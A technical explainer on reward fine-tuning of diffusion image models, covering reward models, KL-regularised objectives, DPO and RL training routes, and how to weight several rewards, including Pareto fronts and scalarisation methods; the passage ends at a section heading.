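# Fine-tuning diffusion models on several rewards and adjusting them to different users' preferences

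## What does it mean to fine-tune a diffusion model on a reward?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen all work this way, and the same method can produce video, audio and molecules. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, so it learns to produce similar images, including dull ones and ones that match only part of their captions. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further towards a narrower goal. In reward fine-tuning, the goal is to generate images that get higher scores from a reward model, which scores each image for one quality, such as visual appeal or fidelity to the prompt.

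People disagree about which quality matters most in a picture, and the same person may prioritize different qualities in different pictures. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to fine-tune a model on several rewards at once and let the user choose how much weight each one gets. All of these methods build on fine-tuning with a single reward.

### Noising and denoising

The modern recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Half of it is fixed: a procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to an image a thousand times over, until almost nothing of the image survives. Since Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, one can jump straight to any intermediate step $t$:

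$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + s_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is standard random noise. As $t$ grows, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and $s_t$ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The other half is a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model parameters, the numbers that training changes. The network takes the noisy image, the step number and (in a text-to-image model) the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Each training step picks an image, a random $t$ and some random noise, mixes them, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of the prediction:

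$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

This loss simplifies the one derived from the likelihood of the data, which gives each step its own weight. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, this cut the FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. They attribute the improvement to the simplified loss putting less emphasis on nearly clean images, which are easy to denoise, and so more on harder ones.

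To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, it runs the network to predict the noise, subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The original model needed a thousand runs of the network per image, but current samplers need a few dozen or fewer.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because rearranging the mixing formula gives the estimate $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - s_t\,\epsilon_\theta)/a_t$. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in one minimises the error in the other. Several fine-tuning methods use this estimate as a rough preview of the finished image when the current one is only partly denoised.

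Noise prediction also has a geometric interpretation. The score of a noisy image is the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$, the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. (This score is unrelated to the scores that reward models give.) *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score equals the best possible noise prediction divided by $-s_t$, so removing predicted noise moves the image toward higher probability. Most networks predict the noise rather than the score, partly because the score can grow without limit as the noise level $s_t$ approaches zero, while the noise they predict keeps a constant size.

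Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise to image along a straight line between them. What follows applies to both diffusion and flow matching, with small changes.

### The reward models

The CLIP score is the oldest of the usual rewards. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images from the web to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. The score is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a prompt's vector. It measures how well the image fits the prompt, and was not designed to measure the image's quality.

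The aesthetic predictor, by contrast, ignores the prompt. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, report that it was trained on people's ratings of photographs, from AVA, and of generated images, from Simulacra. VILA, a later aesthetic scorer used in some of the multi-reward work, was trained on people's comments on photographs as well as on ratings.

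Other reward models were trained on people's comparisons of images made for the same prompt. *Human Preference Score* (2023) introduced HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such comparisons. Its score is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced a model of the same name, whose annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which was trained on the choices of people generating images for their own purposes on a public web app. HPS v2 was trained on comparisons by 57 contractors without special training in art.

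| Reward model | Human data behind it | Size | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Captions from the web | – | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | Ratings of photographs and generated images | – | 56.8% |
| HPS | Choices by Discord users | 25,000 choices | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | Rankings by hired annotators | 137,000 pairs | 61.1% |
| PickScore | Choices by web-app users | 584,000 choices | 70.5% |
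| HPS v2 | Rankings by hired contractors | 798,000 choices | – |

The last column comes from Kirstain and colleagues, who tested how often each model predicted which of two images a user had picked. Ties earn half a point, so guessing yields 56.8%, and the aesthetic predictor did no better. PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same app as the test data. It beat the human testers, who scored 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind. When PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often ranked the prettier image higher, sometimes even when that image matched the prompt less well.

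None of these numbers is close to 100%, partly because people disagree about which image is better. When Wu and colleagues had several annotators compare images from two similar versions of Stable Diffusion, the annotators agreed only 65.2% of the time. A preference model combines such choices into a single ranking that some of the annotators would reject. Newer versions of HPS keep appearing, such as *HPSv3* (2025), but work from late 2026 still uses version 2.1 for training.

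### The objective and its solution

Training a diffusion model only to maximise the average reward leads to reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. A reward model is an approximation fitted to a finite set of choices, and it gives high scores to some images that nobody would pick. With strong enough optimisation, the diffusion model learns to produce these images, and the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

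Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) illustrate the early stages of reward hacking in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with five methods and compared the results at reward levels chosen to avoid pronounced hacking. Even at these levels, one method, DRaFT-LV, raised PickScore from 21.5 to 23.4 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.290 to 0.274 and halved the variety among images for the same prompt. Models trained on HPS v2.1 with two other methods produced some animals with human-like faces.

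The standard defence is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, the pre-trained model from which fine-tuning starts:

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ over images drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The KL strength $\alpha$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference. Every term also depends on the prompt $c$, but the formulas here omit it where it doesn't affect the reasoning.

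This problem has an exact solution, and a line of algebra is enough to find it. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p = p^*$. So the best fine-tuned model is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\alpha)$ and then rescaled.

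Suppose two images are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher. With $\alpha = 1$, fine-tuning makes the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\alpha = 10$ the factor is 1.1, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. A small $\alpha$ concentrates the model on a few high-scoring images, which reduces diversity and makes over-optimisation more likely. A large $\alpha$ limits both problems by keeping the model close to the reference, but the reward barely improves. An image that the reference model can never produce stays impossible at any $\alpha$.

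Knowing the formula for $p^*$ is not enough to draw images from it. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing $Z$ would require an integral over all possible images, and that a diffusion model can generate samples but offers no practical way to compute $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for a given image. In addition, the factor $\exp(r/\alpha)$ applies to finished images, whereas the network works on noisy ones and would have to account for the finished images each could become.

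A crude workaround is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, and human raters preferred the selected image to the model's ordinary output with a win rate of 71.4%. But this requires generating a whole batch for every picture, and a batch of reasonable size is unlikely to contain images that are rare under the reference model. Training does the extra computation once, changing the parameters until ordinary denoising samples from a distribution close to $p^*$.

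### Three training routes

Reinforcement learning was one of the earliest ways to fine-tune a diffusion model on a reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, which treats denoising as a chain of decisions. The state is the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward is given only when the image is complete. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, but the probability of each step is easy to compute because the step is a Gaussian whose mean the network sets. The update then makes the steps that led to a high reward more likely.

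Two methods from 2023, DDPO and DPOK, established this approach. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), DDPO applied it to compressibility, aesthetic quality and prompt alignment, while DPOK trained on ImageReward and added the KL penalty. Because nobody can compute the KL divergence between finished images, DPOK instead uses the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. This sum is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images, so keeping it small limits that divergence too.

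Reinforcement learning only needs the reward to be a number, so the reward can be a file size or a person's rating. However, its updates are noisy, which can make training unstable. Among the methods now in use, Flow-GRPO applies the same kind of update to flow-matching models and compares each image with others made for the same prompt. DiffusionNFT sorts complete images into better and worse ones and trains on both with a loss much like the one from pre-training, without using step-by-step probabilities.

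The second route is backpropagation through the reward. Most reward models are neural networks, so we can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then use the chain rule to work back through the denoising steps and find how the parameters should change. This makes far better use of each image than reinforcement learning does. However, storing every step takes a lot of memory, and the method is prone to over-optimisation because it follows the reward model's own gradient.

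The methods on this route differ mainly in how they shorten the chain. ReFL scores a one-step preview from a randomly chosen step. DRaFT and AlignProp score the finished image and save memory in other ways. Passaro and colleagues' method computes the gradient once on the finished image, adds fresh noise to that image at several levels, and uses that gradient as the training target at each level. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in about three GPU hours.

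### Learning from pairs: Diffusion-DPO

The third route does without a separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of images, one preferred ($x^+$) and one rejected ($x^-$). It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(x^+ \succ x^- \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^+) - r(c,x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

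The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 95% with a lead of three. PickScore's developers fitted their model with essentially this formula, adjusting the scores to make the predicted chances match the recorded choices.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique first developed for language models, rearranges the formula for the solution $p^*$ to give the reward in terms of the model. If a model $p$ is optimal for some reward, that reward must be $r = \alpha\log(p/p_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the intractable $Z$, which is the same for both images, and leaves a loss on the model itself.

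For diffusion models $p(x)$ is still out of reach, and Diffusion-DPO needs a few more moves. It considers the whole denoising path, approximates the unknown paths that lead to a given image by simply adding noise to that image, and bounds the resulting sum by a term that involves one random step. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* gives the derivation in full. With $\Delta(x)$ for the change in denoising error relative to the reference model, the loss is:

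$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\alpha\,T\,\lambda_t\,\big[\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\big]\Big)$$

$$\Delta(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

- $\Delta(x_t^+)$ compares the two models on a noised copy of the preferred image. It is negative when the model in training predicts the noise better than the reference model does.
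- $\Delta(x_t^-)$ is the same comparison for the rejected image. The loss falls when the first quantity drops below the second.
- $T$ is the number of denoising steps; it appears because one random step stands in for all of them. The factor $\lambda_t$ depends only on the noise level.
- $\alpha$ is the KL strength again. When it is large, a small departure from the reference model already satisfies the loss, and training has little reason to go further.
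- $-\log\sigma$ flattens out once a pair is well separated, so most of the training effort goes to pairs the model still gets wrong.

At the start of training both models are identical, so the bracket is zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$ to the loss. The loss depends only on the difference inside the bracket. This is a weakness, because the loss can fall even when the model gets worse on the preferred image, as long as it worsens more on the rejected one.

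In exchange, training is simple because it doesn't require generating images or running a reward model. Stable Diffusion 3's developers used this method on their large models. But the method depends on pairs collected in advance, often from other generators.

### LoRA adapters

All three routes can change every parameter of the network, but many experiments train a LoRA adapter instead (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). A layer of the network is essentially a large matrix $W$. LoRA freezes it and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

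$$W' = W + \gamma\,BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers. With rank 32, which Passaro and colleagues used, $B$ is 1,024 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 1,024, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, a sixteenth as many. Switching the adapter off gives back the reference model without a second copy in memory, and storing one adapter per reward takes little space.

The factor $\gamma$ is also useful after training. DRaFT tests early stopping, a KL penalty and reducing the adapter's scale as remedies for over-optimisation, and according to Liu and colleagues, reducing the scale worked best.

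### When two rewards pull apart

JPEG compressibility, one of the rewards in the DDPO experiments, clearly shows the limits of a single reward. JPEG uses few bytes for flat, smooth areas and many for texture and sharp edges, so a model trained to produce compressible images drifts towards plain backgrounds and soft shapes. Aesthetic scores tend to favour rich texture and fine detail, so an image that is excellent by one measure will usually be mediocre by the other.

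Learned rewards conflict less sharply. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares several preference-trained versions of Stable Diffusion XL. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised the average ImageReward from 0.51 to 0.76 and left the aesthetic score at 5.99. Another method, MaPO, raised the aesthetic score to 6.12 but barely changed PickScore or the CLIP score. The paper's own method improved every score except the aesthetic one, which fell to 5.94, but on two other sets of prompts it improved the aesthetic score too. So the conflict depends on the prompts and the method as well as the rewards.

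One fine-tuned model cannot suit both someone who needs a small file for a web page and someone who wants a poster. Changing $\alpha$ does not help, because it only sets how far the model moves towards the same reward $r$. The simplest fix is to replace $r$ with a weighted sum of several rewards and let the weights differ between users.

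## What does weighting several rewards ask the model to produce?

The simplest way to state a preference among several rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ is to attach a number to each. These preference weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are non-negative and sum to one. They turn an image's list of scores into a single score:

$$r_w(x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)$$

A scalarisation is a rule that turns several scores into one, and a weighted sum is a linear scalarisation. If the first reward measures fidelity to the prompt and the second measures visual appeal, $w = (0.8, 0.2)$ favours literal pictures over pretty ones, and $w = (0.2, 0.8)$ does the reverse. Since the weighted sum $r_w$ is itself a reward, the formula for the best model still applies. But the best model for equal weights doesn't always produce what a user would expect from "half of each".

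### The Pareto front

Some images can be compared without preference weights. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates. From an image on the front, the only way to raise one reward is to lower another.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, define the Pareto front separately for each prompt, because the best attainable scores differ between prompts. They estimate it by generating 50 images for a prompt and discarding the dominated ones. They point out that rewards conflict mainly near the front; a mediocre image can often improve on every reward at once.

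*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) compares whole models instead of single images. One model dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. An image can lie on the front of single images even though a model that always produced it would be dominated. This matters for what a weighted sum can deliver.

### Multiplying the single-reward models

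Let $p_i$ be the best model $p^*$ for reward $r_i$ alone. The best model for the weighted sum is

$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)\Big)$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. And because the preference weights sum to one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ equals the product of the factors $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,w_i}$. Grouping the terms by reward gives

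$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \Big[p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r_i(x)/\alpha\big)\Big]^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The best model for any balance of rewards is a geometric mixture of the single-reward models, formed by raising each model's probability to the power of its preference weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling. The single-reward models therefore determine the best model for every balance in between, so interpolation is possible in principle.

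Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply this rule to language models, multiplying the probabilities that several fine-tuned models give to each possible next word. They also allow negative preference weights, used to get less of a quality, as long as all the weights sum to one. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) covers other sums. In that case, the product also includes the reference model's probabilities, raised to whatever exponent brings the sum back to one.

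The identity assumes that every $p_i$ is exactly optimal and that they all share the same reference model and $\alpha$. It also holds only for finished images, not for the noisy intermediate images in the diffusion process.

### An example with three images

Suppose the reference model can produce only three images, all equally likely. Image A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, written (1, 0). Image B scores (0, 1), and image C, a compromise, scores (0.6, 0.6). Let $\alpha = 0.2$ and give both rewards a preference weight of 0.5.

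The weighted scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing by $\alpha$ and taking exponentials gives 12.2, 12.2 and 20.1, so C gets 20.1/44.5, or about 45% of the probability. If C's scores were (0.4, 0.4) instead, its exponential would fall to 7.4 and its share to about 23%.

| Scores of C | Preference weight on reward 1 | A | B | C | Average of reward 1 | Average of reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
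| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.75 | 64% | 5% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 88% | 1% | 12% | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.75 | 80% | 7% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 95% | 1% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The geometric mixture differs a lot from picking one of the two single-reward models at random for each image. With C at (0.6, 0.6), each model produces C only 12% of the time, so random picking does too. Multiplying the models' probabilities raises this to 45%, because each model gives the other's most likely output a probability near zero, while both give C a reasonable probability.

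The first row also shows that a KL penalty can lead to a model that another model dominates. The balanced model averages 0.55 on both rewards, while a model that always produced C would average 0.6 on both. Golan and colleagues restate a classical theorem that if every preference weight is positive, no available model dominates the one with the highest weighted sum of average rewards. This is because a dominating model would have a higher weighted sum. With a KL penalty, the theorem rules out domination only by models that stay at least as close to the reference as the chosen one. Always producing C gives a KL divergence of 1.10 from the reference, compared with 0.03 for the balanced model.

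### When a lottery beats the compromise

With C at (0.4, 0.4), none of the three images dominates another, so C is still on the Pareto front. But its weighted score is 0.4 whatever the preference weights, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so no weighted sum ranks C first. C's share peaks at 23%, less than the third it had before fine-tuning. A user who asks for a balance therefore mostly gets one of the two extremes, A or B, at random. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces C's share further, to 6% under equal preference weights at $\alpha = 0.05$.

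A trade-off is "supported" if some weighted sum ranks it first, and linear scalarisation can find only supported ones. Sometimes it misses nearly the whole front. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) gives an example with two costs, where lower is better:

$$c_2 = 1 - 0.5\,c_1 - 0.5\,c_1^2, \qquad 0 \le c_1 \le 1$$

No point on this curve dominates another. The middle point has losses of 0.5 and 0.625, which average 0.5625, while each end has losses of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. With equal weights, both ends have a lower average loss than every point between them, and with unequal weights, one end has the lowest weighted loss.

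These gaps disappear if the aim is high average rewards. Suppose one model has average rewards $(a_1, a_2)$ and another has $(b_1, b_2)$. Using the first for a fraction $t$ of the images and the second for the rest gives averages of $t a_i + (1-t) b_i$, which lie on the straight line between the two points. The set of average rewards that distributions can reach is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points, so its front has no dents for a weighted sum to miss. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that, for decision-making agents, mixtures of policies likewise fill the gaps between individual policies, and no policy dominates a mixture on the resulting surface. In the example, choosing between A and B by coin flip gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C's (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards.

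Whether that is a good answer depends on how people use the images. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. Someone who generates one image is in much the same position, but a designer who generates fifty drafts and keeps the best might prefer the lottery.

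*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the criterion that suits a single picture, which is to combine the rewards for each outcome into a score and then average the scores. The alternative is to average each reward first and then combine the averages. Both orders give the same result for a weighted sum, so a user needs a nonlinear scalarisation to express a dislike of lotteries and cannot do it by changing $w$.

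### How the outcome moves with the preference weights

With a single reward, the only thing to adjust is the KL strength, and the effect is predictable. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that the average reward never falls as $1/\alpha$ rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the reward. Two rewards behave less simply. Write $w$ for the preference weight on $r_1$ and $1-w$ for the one on $r_2$. Then

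$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r_2(x)/\alpha}\, e^{w u(x)}, \qquad u(x) = \frac{r_1(x) - r_2(x)}{\alpha}$$

Only the last factor depends on $w$. The average of any quantity $\varphi$ under $p_w$ is a fraction, with $\varphi\, e^{wu}$ averaged in the numerator and $e^{wu}$ in the denominator. Differentiating it with the quotient rule gives $\mathbb{E}[\varphi u] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi]\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, which is the covariance of $\varphi$ and $u$. *A convexity property of expectations under exponential weights* (2007) proves this as a general lemma. Setting $\varphi = r_1$, and then $\varphi = r_2$, gives

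$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]}{dw} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_2]}{dw} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2) - \mathrm{Var}(r_2)}{\alpha}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)/\alpha$, which is never negative. So raising $w$ never moves the difference between the two averages away from what the user asked for.

The average of $r_1$ itself can fall, however, when the covariance of the two rewards exceeds the variance of $r_1$. This condition is $\rho\,\sigma_2 > \sigma_1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. It can hold only if the second reward is positively correlated with the first and varies more.

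A user who puts all the preference weight on one reward can get a lower average of that reward than a user who puts none on it. Suppose there are two possible images, X and Y, which score (0, 0) and (1, 3) on two rewards. Both are equally likely before fine-tuning, and $\alpha = 1$. With all the weight on the second reward, Y gets 95% of the probability, so the first reward averages 0.95. With all the weight on the first reward, Y gets only 73%, so the first reward averages 0.73.

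This happens because both rewards favour Y, but the second favours it three times as strongly. Moving preference weight to the first reward reduces Y's total reward advantage, so the KL penalty keeps the model closer to the reference. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) treats this kind of distribution in general, with a separate strength for each quantity; here the strengths would be $w_1/\alpha$ and $w_2/\alpha$. Raising one strength alone never lowers the expected reward it applies to, but preference weights must sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. The user who cares only about the first reward can recover the 95% by cutting $\alpha$ to a third of its value.

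The effect also disappears if we subtract the KL penalty from each expected reward. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tracks this quantity, $\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$, for each reward, and it never moves in the wrong direction. In the two-image example, it rises from 0.45 to 0.62 for the first reward. This is reassuring about the optimisation, but users looking at the images see only the reward, without the penalty subtracted.

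Equal steps in $w$ do not produce equal steps in the outcome either. In the first half of the table, moving $w$ from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the average of the first reward by 0.28, but the next step of the same size raises it by only 0.12. Jiang and colleagues show that the speed along the front, measured in their penalised rewards, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\alpha}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)$$

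As the preference weight changes, the outcome changes fastest where the model still produces images that score very differently on the two rewards. On a small benchmark in which an agent trades treasure against travel time, evenly spaced weights left the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes 17 times as wide as the smallest. Choosing the weights by distance along the Pareto front cut that ratio to 1.45. A preference slider for images could use the same correction, so that moving it halfway produces half the visible change.

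### Rewards need a common scale

The effect of the weights depends on the units of the rewards. When Ba and colleagues scored images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average was 0.29 for HPS, 0.34 for CLIP, 6.3 for the aesthetic predictor and 22.7 for PickScore. For a given weight, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies from image to image, not on its average. Adding a constant to a reward multiplies every image's probability by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

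Multiplying a reward by a constant changes the result. If $r_1$ becomes ten times as large, equal preference weights have the same effect as weights of 0.91 and 0.09 on the original rewards, with $\alpha$ divided by 5.5. The user's slider is still at one half, so $w$ describes the user's preference only if the rewards share a scale.

One remedy is to adjust the rewards by hand. For instance, stretching an aesthetic score's range from 0 to 1 out to −2 to 2 would quadruple its influence. Subtracting 19 from PickScore would make the numbers easier to compare but would not change the ideal model.

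A more systematic fix is to divide each reward by its standard deviation. Golan and colleagues show that when a common training recipe adds the raw rewards and standardises only the total, the effective ratio between two rewards is $w_1\sigma_1 / w_2\sigma_2$ instead of $w_1/w_2$, so the more variable reward gets more influence than the user asked for. Equal standard deviations also rule out the backwards effect, because the covariance cannot then exceed either variance. This protection is only local, because the standard deviations change as the model moves away from the images used to measure them.

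Equal preference weights can also produce very unequal gains because some rewards are easier to raise than others. Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP, HPS and two newer reward models: ICT, which measures how well image and text match, and HP, which predicts human preference. With equal weights, the fine-tuned model beat the original 83% of the time on HPS but only 47% to 52% of the time on the other three. When they cut the HPS weight from a quarter to a tenth, the win rate on HPS was still 80%. Standardising puts the scores in comparable units, but it doesn't make two rewards equally easy to improve or measure how much a person values one standard deviation of each.

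### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The main alternative to the weighted sum looks only at the worst shortfall. Let $z_i$ be an ideal value for reward $i$, such as the best score any image reaches. Tchebycheff scalarisation then looks for the image that minimises

$$\max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i - r_i(x)\big)$$

*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) traces the Tchebycheff method to a 1976 paper by Bowman and places it at one end of a family of methods, with the weighted sum at the other. The methods differ in how heavily they count the largest shortfall. The weighted sum adds all the shortfalls, while Tchebycheff counts only the largest.

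Suppose the same three images are compared with C at (0.4, 0.4), an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal preference weights. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B but only 0.3 for C, so C ranks first. Using the negative of this shortfall as the reward, with $\alpha = 0.2$ as before, gives C 58% of the probability, compared with 23% under the weighted sum. In general, the method can reach the unsupported parts of a front that weighted sums miss. *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses it for this reason in hardware-software co-design, where trade-offs among four objectives are often non-convex.

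The extra reach is useful only if the rewards conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the method to improve the software around AI agents, reports a search in which one candidate ended up best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off to explore.

The method can also favour balance too much. If C's rewards fall to (0.1, 0.1), it still gets 39% of the probability, more than either A or B, although few people would choose a picture that does badly on both rewards. The method also favours the compromise only when it is applied to each image before averaging. When applied to average rewards, it ranks the coin flip between A and B, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.25, above C at (0.4, 0.4), whose shortfall is 0.3.

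Another drawback for diffusion models is that the maximum of several terms does not split into a sum, so the exponents no longer add and the single-reward models no longer determine the best model for each balance. This is a strong reason to keep the weighted sum when combining separately trained models. Even in a single model trained for all balances, Golan and colleagues got smoother control from linear weighting than from a Tchebycheff variant.

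## How is a model trained on several rewards at one fixed balance?

A common approach is to choose the preference weights once, add up the weighted rewards and fine-tune on the total, using any training method that works for a single reward. The resulting model has one fixed compromise between the rewards. Researchers have since found other ways to reach such a compromise, and adjustable models reuse many of the same parts.

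### Adding up the rewards

Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each image's total reward $R^i$ into an advantage:

$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the prompt asks for a shop sign with certain words on it. One reward is text accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from software that reads the sign. The other is PickScore divided by 26, which brings it into a similar range. With equal preference weights, four images might score as follows:

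| Image | Text accuracy | PickScore ÷ 26 | Advantage from text accuracy alone | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.87 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.88 | −1.26 | −1.26 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so PickScore has almost no effect. PickScore has a higher average than text accuracy, but text accuracy varies 20 times as much within the group. Image D gets the strongest push downwards even though it has the best PickScore.

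In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the plain sum of text accuracy, text colour and PickScore. Text accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.94 and the colour score from 0.81 to 0.95, but PickScore rose only from 22.24 to 22.59. Giving PickScore a larger weight would help, but finding the right weight takes repeated training runs.

### Learning only from the best trade-offs

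In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to do without preference weights. Their method generates a batch of images for one prompt, scores each image on every reward, and sets the rewards of dominated images to zero. The reinforcement learning update therefore uses only the images on the batch's Pareto front, which made up about 20% to 30% of a batch of 256.

This selection keeps compromises that a weighted sum would miss, such as an image scoring (0.4, 0.4) alongside others scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1). But Parrot also trains on the two extremes, and the filter removes fewer images with each added reward. If the rewards were independent, a batch of 256 would contain about 6 undominated images with two rewards and about 44 with four. The four-reward figure is 17% of the batch, not far below the share Parrot kept in practice.

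The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four rewards: VILA for aesthetics, a preference model trained on Pick-a-Pic, the CLIP score, and a model that predicts whether a picture evokes positive emotions. The baseline, DPOK with a weight of a quarter on each reward, raised the average of the four scores by 0.6%, while Parrot raised it by 22.6%. This gap probably overstates the value of the selection, because the baseline barely improved on any reward, which looks more like weak training than a bad balance. The training curves are more direct evidence, because training with either of two sets of preference weights raised the aesthetic score but lowered the emotion score, whereas Parrot raised all four scores.

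Those results come from training the image model alone. The full system also trains a language model to add detail to the user's prompt. Adding the language model made the pictures prettier but lowered their CLIP score against the original prompt to 0.167, below the 0.232 of the untouched Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Win rates instead of scores

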